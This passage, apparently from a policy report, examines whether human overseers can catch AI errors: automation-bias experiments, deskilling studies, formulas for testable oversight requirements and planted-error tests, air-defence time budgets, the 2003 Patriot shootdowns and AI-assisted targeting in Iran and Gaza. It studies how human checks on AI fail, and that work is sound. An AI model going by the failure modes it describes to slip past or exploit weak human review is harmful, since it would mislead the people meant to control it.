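Overseers also reject good advice. The experiment closest to the bank example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

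A third of the professionals worked alone. A third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a somewhat lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help, and the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Professionals working without AI had tended to favour women. Those using the fair model showed no such preference, and those using the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. Yet they followed neither model closely. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model's advice, but on average they earned no more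 than colleagues without AI.

In this study, human oversight let through some of the discrimination it was supposed to stop and lost accuracy that the software could have supplied. EU Policy Lab (2025), presenting the same research, concluded that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. The sample was large and made up of professionals, but the stakes were low, with average earnings of about €4 to €6, and real lenders do not judge applicants by how fast they add numbers.

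So if the bank lets officers overrule the software, someone also has to tell them what counts as a good reason to do so, and then check who gets the loans.

### What is known about soldiers

Rules for armed forces need evidence from military personnel, and there is very little. The best-known experiment on automation bias in a security task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, were told whether that adviser had completed extensive testing or was still being tested, and could change their answer.

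Susceptibility to automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could confirm the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public group. Those percentages include trials where the AI was right. Among the easier trials where it was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for factors such as age,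 sex and knowledge of AI.

Both groups were far more likely to ignore the AI when it was right. Cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

The paper suggests that West Point's training deserves some of the credit, but acknowledges that this cannot be proved. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, volunteered in return for a little course credit, and were already better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52%. The statistical model adjusts for the practice scores, but it cannot adjust for everything that separates people who choose West Point from people who don't. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the experiment also could not test whether people miss a threat that the machine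 fails to flag, which may be the more important kind of error for an air-defence crew.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their participants were students who spent a median of twelve minutes on a survey, so nobody can safely infer from the results how an experienced targeting officer behaves in the tenth hour of a shift, with a commander waiting.

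Many of these experiments use laypeople, and nearly all use invented cases, short sessions and low stakes. These limitations could bias the results in either direction. Real overseers have more reason to be careful, and professionals may do better than people who sign up for online tasks, who gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. But short experiments leave out the months of uneventful monitoring during which attention and skill would be expected to decline.

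### Whether overseers lose the skill they need

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work takes away the practice people need when the automation fails. A rule that relies on someone to take over from a machine works only if that person can still do the task.

The most widely reported evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination, and counted only the examinations that doctors did without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4%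 of 648 in the three months after. This relative fall of about a fifth held after adjustment for other factors.

The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the fall might reflect a change in the patients, the season or the workload. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

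*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that ran from 2021 to 2025 and found no such loss of skill. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The hypothesis was that the software would improve detection and that the improvement would last. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning.

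The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian estimate is compatible with both no change and a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, which overlaps with the Polish result. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described a different study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software over time. Skill loss is a plausible risk that nobody has measured well. Drafters can address it with a modest requirement that overseers periodically do some of the work unaided and that their performance be recorded.

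### What has helped, and where it failed

The most obvious remedy for automation bias is to make people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. A review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best measures against this bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it for themselves. Whether people need to judge first is less clear. In the 2026 physician trial that *AI Consilium* describes, the AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The aircraft experiments also suggest a drawback. Every participant answered before getting advice, and both groups then rejected a great deal of correct advice. Some participants may have been attached to their first answer, a possibility the study acknowledges. Asking for an independent judgement first therefore makes most sense where following a wrong output does much more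 damage than ignoring a right one.

Telling people how reliable a system is influences some of them. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. For the public sample the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, so the label made practically no difference. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, regardless of the label, so the result shows that cadets paid attention to information about reliability but not that it improved their decisions.

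Explanations of AI output have a mixed record. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations. But in a randomised study that *AI Consilium* cites, clinicians who received systematically biased recommendations became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Another study found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with whatever diagnosis they saw. These findings would fit together if explanations mainly persuade people to accept the AI's output, which helps when the AI is right, as it usually is, and harms when it is wrong. A rule written to catch AI errors may therefore have no effect on them if it requires only explanations.

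General training in AI seems to do little to help. Twenty hours of it did not protect the Pakistani physicians, and programmers who often delegated work to AI agents caught no more hidden errors than those who seldom did. Skill at the underlying task mattered more. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although the top and bottom groups had only seven and six people. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, advice from language models helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists, and biased advice removed much of the benefit. Employers may therefore be tempted to assign oversight to junior staff because they gain most from the AI, even though they are also the least able to see when it is wrong.

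Showing people their own failures looks more promising. Halfway through the coding study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed in fuller tests. They fixed 27.8% of hidden errors before seeing this and 51.4% afterwards. Every participant got the feedback, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Their confidence remained as badly matched to their results as before. The effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off after one correct task, so an organisation would probably have to plant errors regularly and tell people afterwards which ones they had missed.

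The effect of holding people accountable for results is harder to assess. The hiring and lending professionals had money at stake in their choices and still did no better with AI than without it. Their interviews suggest that it matters to whom the overseer is accountable. Someone accountable only to an employer will tend to overrule the software when it threatens the employer's interests, but an applicant who suffers discrimination can't count on the overseer to step in.

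People can also divide the work with the AI so that nobody has to check everything. In the 2026 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It* described barring the agent in advance from certain directories and commands, limits that still apply when the user's attention wanders.

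Green proposes that an agency wanting to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public must be able to review this justification, and the agency may not start until it has approval. Without the evidence, the agency may not use the algorithm in its decisions at all. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can test the oversight, rather than on the official who does the overseeing. It would also stop many systems, because hardly any organisation has tested its own overseers the way these experiments tested their participants.

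## Writing a requirement that can be tested

To prove that its oversight works, as Green proposes, an agency first needs a definition of "works". Many rules require only something like "a human shall review outputs". Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* gives the definition that systems engineers use, in which a requirement must be unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for the product to be acceptable. The review rule fails the first two conditions because it doesn't specify who must review the outputs or how closely, so a trainee's glance could count.

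Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's defence research laboratory, drew on a NATO research group that tried to write better requirements. The group uses six dimensions of human control: the person's freedom to choose, ability to change what the system does, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. It drafted sample requirements for each. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand what is happening, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with its own measurable figure and acceptance test, which is most of the difficulty.

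Turning the principle into a requirement with the brackets filled in takes six steps. The table applies them to the bank whose software recommends refusing loans, and shows which activity in ISO 9241-210, the human-centred design standard, supplies the material for each step.

| Step | What the drafter writes down for the bank | ISO activity |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use and foreseeable misuse | Which loans, which officers, how many files a day, and how people might cut corners | Context of use |
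| Divide the tasks | What the software does and what the officer decides | User requirements, then design |
| State what the person must know, see, be able to do and be authorised to do | Reasons for each score, access to the full file, power to approve | User requirements |
| Set operating limits | Loan types, software version, daily workload | Context of use and user requirements |
| Set a pass mark | Share of wrong refusals caught, share of sound ones overturned | User requirements, then evaluation |
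| Name the evidence to keep | Test results and a log of decisions | Evaluation |

### How far the ISO cycle goes

Understanding the context of use means finding out who the users are, what they are trying to do and the conditions they work in. At the bank, a design team would sit with loan officers and record how many files they clear, how often the phone interrupts them, and what happens to an officer who often disagrees with the software. The team would also talk to applicants.

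The idea of foreseeable misuse comes from product safety, so a team that follows the usability cycle has to add it deliberately. A draft of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) defines misuse as improper interaction with a technology, in ways its makers did not intend, that leads to an undesired effect. It defines disuse as neglect of features that would have helped. It is misuse when a manager applies the software to small-business loans, and disuse when an officer stops opening the page of reasons. Both are predictable, so the requirement should address them.

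ISO wants the team to specify user requirements with measurable criteria, tied to a particular context, that someone can test later. It also wants the team to resolve conflicts between requirements. For example, the bank's managers will want speed, while its officers will want time to read. If nobody resolves this conflict in writing, the daily quota will determine how much time officers have.

The team then starts the design by assigning tasks, building simple prototypes and trying them with officers. It can evaluate the design through user tests, expert inspection against guidelines, or monitoring after release. If officers miss wrong refusals because the score sits at the top of the screen and they read nothing below it, the team can move the score and test again. It may also find that the requirement itself was wrong and go back to revise it.

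The evaluation in the ISO cycle is meant to improve the design, so it does not have to produce a pass or fail result. An acceptance test needs a pass mark fixed in advance and a tester who does not answer to the supplier. A team that has followed the cycle will know which tasks to test and under what conditions, but the standard does not set the pass mark.

### Dividing the work

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes that only people make moral decisions in such teams, meaning decisions that affect human values such as physical safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made. Assigning a decision to a person is not enough if the person can't make it. The paper gives the example of a car that unexpectedly hands full control to its driver in difficult motorway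 traffic, when the driver has neither the time nor the awareness to use it.

The line between making a decision and carrying it out is blurred. A guided torpedo carries out a decision its crew made at launch. A mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat, has more discretion in carrying out its orders, and the chapter leaves experts to judge when that discretion amounts to a decision. The chapter's rule excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, which would rule out the bank's software, because a credit score is meant to influence the officer. The rule is more useful to a drafter as a question (which decisions here affect someone's life, and who makes them?) than as text to copy into a requirement.

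Timing also matters to the division. A person who decides on the spot has the latest information but may have no time to think, while one who decides beforehand has time but must guess at the conditions. The chapter recommends making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. In their later paper on team design patterns, van Diggelen and colleagues describe five arrangements and what each requires.

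| Pattern | How people control the machine | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | One person directs or supervises it as it acts | An accurate picture of the situation and reliable communications |
| Distributed real-time control | Several people share the work | A complete picture across the team, though each member may hold only part of it |
| Prior control | Someone gives precise instructions hours or days ahead | The ability to anticipate every morally important situation, and predictable surroundings |
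| Goal-based control | Someone sets a goal and the machine chooses its actions | The same foresight, plus an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions |
| Human–machine teaming | People and machines work jointly and consult when they need to | Justified trust, built up over time, and a machine that can coordinate |

The paper illustrates prior control with a drone that photographs a village at low altitude along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. The planner has made the moral decision properly and stays in control as long as the village matches what the planner imagined. If the drone meets a funeral procession nobody foresaw, the planner may have lost control without knowing it. A tester could ask planners to list what might go wrong, then simulate the mission with events they did not list.

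Goal-based control requires much more. In the paper's example, a fictional small drone hunts a person from a photograph of their face. Its operator would have to know how it treats bystanders, people who look like the target and faces it can't see clearly. The paper considers it unlikely that an operator would know this and calls such a weapon insufficiently controllable.

The advice is to use the simplest pattern that will work and to move down the table only for a compelling reason, such as the speed of events, the need for radio silence, poor communications or the number of machines. High risk and unpredictable surroundings are reasons to stay near the top. In the hardest cases these pressures conflict. In a city fight with jammed radios, communications are too poor for real-time control and conditions are too unpredictable for instructions given the day before. The paper describes human–machine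 teaming as the hoped-for eventual solution, but says machines weren't yet capable of it in 2024. AI agents now often work in large teams, so a lack of capability is probably a smaller problem today than a lack of evidence that would justify a soldier's trust in them.

The bank uses two of the patterns at once. An officer exercises real-time control by deciding each recommended refusal, and the head of lending exercises prior control by setting the cut-off score months earlier. A requirement that covers only the officer leaves the cut-off untested.

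### What the person must know, see and be allowed to do

The NATO group's dimensions can be tested by asking people to use the abilities each one describes. To test whether officers understand the software, a tester can ask them which facts in an application lowered its score. To test whether they can predict it, the tester can show them twenty new applications and ask which ones the software will reject. The tester can also introduce a fault into a training copy of the software and time how long the bank takes to stop it. One of the group's sample requirements is for suitable training environments, which would make such exercises possible.

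Authority is harder to place because the closest dimension, "freedom of choice", concerns the options a system offers. A software supplier cannot stop a manager from demanding an explanation for every override, so this part of the duty has to fall on the bank.

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, arranges similar elements into a sequence for weapons. It starts with knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, which informs "weaponeering" (choosing and preparing a weapon for a particular target) and control over the context, such as where and when to attack. Together, this knowledge and control over the context let commanders predict what the weapon will do, and accountability comes last. The order helps a drafter diagnose a failed test. If operators can't predict what the weapon will do, another warning on the screen will probably not help, and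 better training or tighter limits on use are more likely to work.

Kwik concentrates on the operator, and Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, objects that many other people influence an autonomous weapon. Calvert draws nine principles from work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. Two of them are the tracking and tracing conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The other seven ask a designer to:

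- distinguish people close to the operation from those further away, such as regulators
- treat the machine, its users and its surroundings as one system
- apply the concept both when designing a system and when evaluating it
- feed the findings back into updates and training
- involve everyone with a stake
- spell out how person and machine share control
- build in backups

To apply the principles, a designer maps everyone who can influence the system, checks what each of them knows and can do, and asks whether the machine's behaviour follows human reasons. The resulting diagram has no thresholds, and Calvert's paper does not cover the technical means of satisfying the tracking condition. The exercise would still show that the bank's software supplier could change the scoring model overnight without anyone having a duty to tell the officers, which an officer-centred requirement would miss.

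A test result stays valid only if the system is used within set operating limits. If officers perform well on personal loans under €20,000, that doesn't show they would perform well on mortgages. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's draft calls the tasks and conditions in which people can safely operate a system its "operational envelope". For the bank, this would include the type and size of loan, the software version, the officers' training and the number of files each officer handles in a day. For weapons, Boardman and McNeish mention limits on time, area and behaviour, along with criteria for aborting. The time a person needs for each decision has to be calculated separately.

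### Setting the pass mark

If the purpose of oversight is to reduce errors, a short calculation gives the lowest pass mark that makes sense. Let *p* be the share of the software's recommended refusals that are wrong. Officers catch a share *h* of those, and wrongly overturn a share *f* of the refusals that were right. Without officers the error rate is *p*. With them it is *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, the errors they miss plus the errors they add. Oversight therefore reduces errors only if

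*p·h* > (1 − *p*)*·f*

Suppose that 2% of recommended refusals are wrong and that officers wrongly overturn 1% of the sound ones. Of 10,000 refusals, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are sound, so the officers add 98 errors by approving loans that the bank should have refused. To reduce the total number of errors, they must catch more than 49% of the wrong refusals (98 of 200). The programmers who oversaw a coding agent caught 39% of its hidden errors. If the officers caught the same share, they would correct 78 wrong refusals and add 98 wrong approvals, leaving the bank with 220 errors instead of 200.

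Better software makes the condition harder to meet. If 0.5% of refusals are wrong and officers overturn 1% of the sound ones, they do more harm than good even if they catch every error. With *f* at 1%, this happens whenever *p* is below about 1%. An organisation that upgrades its software may therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one, even if its overseers perform as well as before.

The formula assumes that each override turns a wrong outcome into a right one, or the reverse. That is true of approving or refusing a loan, but not of a diagnosis, where a doctor may reject the machine's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. If doctors choose correctly in only 70% of the cases where they rightly reject the machine, the 49% threshold rises to 70%.

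It also counts all errors as equally bad. If a regulator decides that wrongly refusing an applicant is five times as bad as granting a loan that the bank should have refused, the threshold drops from 49% to about 10%. Because this choice changes the threshold so much, the legislature or the regulator should make it publicly rather than leave it to a supplier's test plan.

Estimating *p* takes some care, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A wrong refusal can be defined as one that breaks the bank's written lending policy, for example because the software misread an income statement. Senior staff can then check a random sample of refusals against the policy.

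A legislature that requires human control for the sake of dignity or responsibility may accept more errors, and the formula can be used to calculate how many. If officers catch only 39% of wrong refusals, the result is 20 extra errors per 10,000 refusals.

### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose the drafter asks for a detection rate of at least 90%. A tester plants wrong refusals among the files and counts how many the officers catch. If their true rate were only 90%, they would catch *n* planted errors in a row with probability 0.9 to the power *n*. The tester wants that probability to be small, so that a perfect score is hard to get by luck. For a required detection rate *R* and confidence *C*, the number of planted errors is

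*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up.

Showing 90% detection with 95% confidence takes 29 planted errors with no misses. At the same confidence, showing 95% detection takes 59 and showing 99% takes 299. Showing only that officers beat the 49% break-even point takes five.

A test that allows no misses often fails good overseers. Officers who catch 95% of errors have only a 23% chance of catching all 29 planted errors. The tester can allow misses by planting more errors. To show the same 90% catch rate at the same confidence, a test can allow one miss in 46 planted errors or two in 61. Officers who catch 99% of errors would pass the 46-error test about 92% of the time, compared with 75% for the 29-error test. Suppliers and buyers should agree on the number of permitted misses before the test, because once they see the results, each side will know which number suits it.

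The test also has to measure wrong overrides, because officers could otherwise score 100% by overturning every refusal. By the same formula, showing that officers leave at least 99% of sound refusals in place takes 299 such refusals with no overrides.

The share of files with errors also matters, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. A test in which one file in ten is wrong will overstate how many errors officers catch at work, where one in fifty is wrong. To plant 29 errors at the real rate of 2%, the tester needs 1,450 files, about seven days' work for an officer who clears 200 a day. In a test that size, the officers can overturn up to seven of the 1,421 sound refusals and still show, with 95% confidence, that they do so less than 1% of the time. Somebody has to check beforehand that those refusals are sound, which is probably the most expensive part of the test.

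If ten officers split the files, the result measures the group and can miss one careless officer. The calculation also assumes that the planted errors resemble the real ones and that catching one doesn't help an officer catch the next. Officers who know a test is under way will look harder than usual, so the tester should spread the files over ordinary weeks. Using old applications with the names removed avoids sending a planted refusal to a real applicant.

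### When to run the tests

Human Readiness Levels provide a timetable. The scale runs from 1 to 9 and parallels Technology Readiness Levels, an older NASA scale for the maturity of a technology. It is published as ANSI/HFES 400, which the American National Standards Institute approved in September 2021 (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2022). The laboratory also describes an Army system for which nobody had properly considered the users' mental and physical capabilities.

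*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) describes all nine levels. Levels 1 to 3 cover research and end with requirements for how people will work with the technology. At levels 4 to 6, developers test models, parts of tasks and prototypes, finishing with tests in a realistic simulation or the real setting. Levels 7 to 9 cover full tests with representative users, approval in real operations and monitoring in use. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* compares the two scales at level 4, where engineers check a component in the laboratory while human-factors specialists try out parts of the task with candidate designs.

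The US Department of Defense announced on 1 August 2025 that it had adopted the scale. *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2025) advises moving a system up the human and technical scales together.

Yalim and Handley pair the two for a machine-learning model that ranks maintenance jobs by urgency. To leave level 1, the developers must know which failure records the model needs, what the engineers and managers who will use it do, and how they interpret those records. At level 3 the developers choose candidate models, plan experiments to compare them, and specify how the system will tell staff that a job is urgent. At level 4 the model has to reach its performance target, and maintenance staff have to try part of the job with a prototype. A bank that followed this scheme would have to find out whether officers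 could use the reasons its scoring model gives before it finished the model. Finding out late is expensive, and *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to ensure safety in automation* estimates that costs may be 100 to 1,000 times higher in later phases than in early design.

Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard defines the levels but gives no process for producing the evidence, relying instead on an organisation's existing policies. A high level is also only as demanding as the requirements developers wrote at level 3. If they wrote "a human shall review outputs", the system could reach level 9 even if officers approve every file without examining it.

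A system that changes needs to be tested again. The NATO group's life cycle runs from law and policy through design, testing, training and use to a debrief, and Boardman and McNeish write that feedback is especially important after a developer retrains a model or a force uses it in a new setting. They also warn that people may control each of several connected systems and still lose control of the combination. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group's report, published on 14 January 2026, contains 17 possible approaches, including technical design, measures for situational awareness and training.

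Van Diggelen and colleagues caution in their 2023 chapter that no simple checklist can capture design for meaningful human control. This is a good reason to test what people can do with the finished system instead of checking off its features.

### A rewritten requirement

For the bank, "a human shall review outputs" could become the following. The figures are illustrative.

1. The bank shall use the current version of the software only to recommend decisions on personal loans of up to €20,000.
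2. Before the bank refuses a loan, a trained loan officer shall decide the application, with the full file and the main reasons for the score on screen.
3. The officer may approve the loan without anyone's consent. The bank shall not count approvals of this kind against the officer.
4. The bank shall not give an officer more files in a day than officers handled in the test.
5. In a test on 1,450 past applications that the software recommended refusing, 29 of them wrongly, the officers shall catch all 29 and approve no more than seven of the rest.
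6. The bank shall keep the test files and results. For each live refusal it shall keep the software version, the score, the reasons shown, how long the officer had the file open, and the officer's decision and grounds.
7. The bank shall repeat the test every year, and before it changes the software, the range of loans or the daily number of files. If the officers fail, the bank shall stop using the recommendations until they pass.

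This version is much longer than the original and covers a single product, and the bank would have to pay for the test. It is also possible to fail. Drafters can look for several signs that a requirement is heading the other way:

- Someone who has understood nothing could comply by clicking.
- "Sufficient" or "appropriate" has survived into the final text without a figure next to it.
- The pass mark covers caught errors and ignores wrong overrides.
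- The operator has a duty that only the supplier can fulfil, such as understanding a score that comes without reasons.
- The people in the test were fresher, better trained or less busy than the people who do the job.
- The supplier has changed the software since the test.
- No system or operator has ever failed the test, and nobody can describe one that would.

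## Fitting the requirement to the time available

The rewritten rule for the bank limits how many files an officer handles in a day. An air-defence crew can't limit how many missiles arrive. A drafter who wants to fill in the NATO group's "[sufficient time]" therefore needs to know how long people take to understand, decide and act, which testers can measure in a simulator. The drafter also needs to know how long the situation leaves them, which is the time budget:

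*time budget = time to impact − time to detect and classify − time the response takes*

As an illustration, suppose a base's radar picks up a missile 30 km away, flying towards the base at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. It will arrive in 44 seconds. If the system takes 10 seconds to classify the missile and an interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach it, a person has 19 seconds to decide whether to fire.

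In those 19 seconds the operator has to notice the alert, look at the track, check for signs that it is a friendly aircraft, decide and act. The 19-second figure is optimistic, because an interceptor launched at the last moment meets the missile above the base. If the crew wants to destroy it 5 km out, they lose another seven seconds. If four missiles arrive together, a lone operator has less than five seconds for each.

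By the same sum, the radar has to detect this missile about 58 km away to leave a person a full minute to decide. At 17 km no time is left. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers 30 km in under 18 seconds, while classification and interception take 25, so no rule could fit a human decision between detection and launch. A requirement that someone approve each launch should therefore state the speeds and detection ranges for which it holds.

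The time budget should be checked against the slow cases, not the average. If a typical crew rejects a false track in 12 seconds but some take 25, a 19-second budget is enough for the typical crew but too short for the slower ones, who in this example are one crew in ten. Designers also should not assume how long people take. Boeing assumed 737 MAX pilots would counter a particular fault within seconds, but two crews could not.

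### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US crew that shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had about a minute to decide, three times the time allowed in the example. The crew was operating Patriot, an Army system for destroying aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

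In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes 35 years of working on the Patriot system as a psychologist. Engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and busier skies, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley found in early studies that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. The Army's view changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

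On 22 March 2003 a battery mistook a Royal Air Force Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence, killing both crew members. The defence minister, Ivor Caplin, told Parliament that there were several causes, including the failure of the aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment (Caplin, 2004). According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the criteria for classifying a track as this kind of missile were too loose for the known Iraqi threat, and the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's crew had a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Flight International adds that the battery was working alone, with nobody to consult, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

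Commanders then put the launchers on standby. Patriot could still pick targets automatically, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check the target first. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile, and found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

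The standby rule had added a human decision, but the person who made it didn't know, or forgot under pressure, that it was the decision to fire. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command found operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight.

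The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that over 30 days Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board called the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine did any damage, but it wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

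US rules had long required "positive human control" of air-defence systems without defining it, and Hawley writes that in practice the requirement could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. An Army general asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The time-budget formula doesn't account for alertness. An operator who hasn't been following the air picture will spend much of that minute working out what is going on, which leaves less time to judge a track.

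### A thousand targets in a day

Time can also run short because there is too much to check. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. Later accounts say more than 1,000. One reviewer checking 1,000 targets round the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each.

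The table compares that pace with a slower one and a faster one. At the start of the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the coalition hit about 2,000 targets in six months. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey made this comparison, according to *FT*, Mail.ru's summary of Financial Times reporting. The faster pace is a reported American ambition to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing The Guardian.

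| Pace | Time per target for one reviewer who never stops | People on 12-hour shifts if each target gets ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in six months | 2 hours 11 minutes | 1 |
| 1,000 in a day | 86 seconds | 14 |
| 1,000 an hour, all day | 3.6 seconds | 334 |

At the first-day pace, spending ten minutes on each target takes about 167 reviewer-hours. If two people check every target separately and each rests for two hours of a shift, the number of reviewers needed rises from 14 to 34. Any large headquarters could find 34 people, so if review time ran short at that pace, the cause would be how commanders staffed the work. At 1,000 decisions an hour, staffing becomes a serious obstacle.

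This arithmetic doesn't show how long American reviewers actually spent. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US had compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and reviewers normally look at a target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Much of the checking could therefore have happened before the war began.

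Software might give reviewers more time, too. The US command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds, marks possible targets and proposes weapons to hit them. Drew Cukor, who led the Pentagon project behind it, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes, three of them for analysis, an analyst whose software did the gathering could study that target for the full 100 minutes or spend three minutes on each of 33 targets.

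Commanders seem to have used much of the gain to increase volume. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. In exercises, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Fourteen reviewers would take up most of a 20-person cell. CSIS also argues that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no error rates to support this.

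### What is known about Gaza and Iran

The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to recommend targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

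The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders can't settle the question without the military's review logs.

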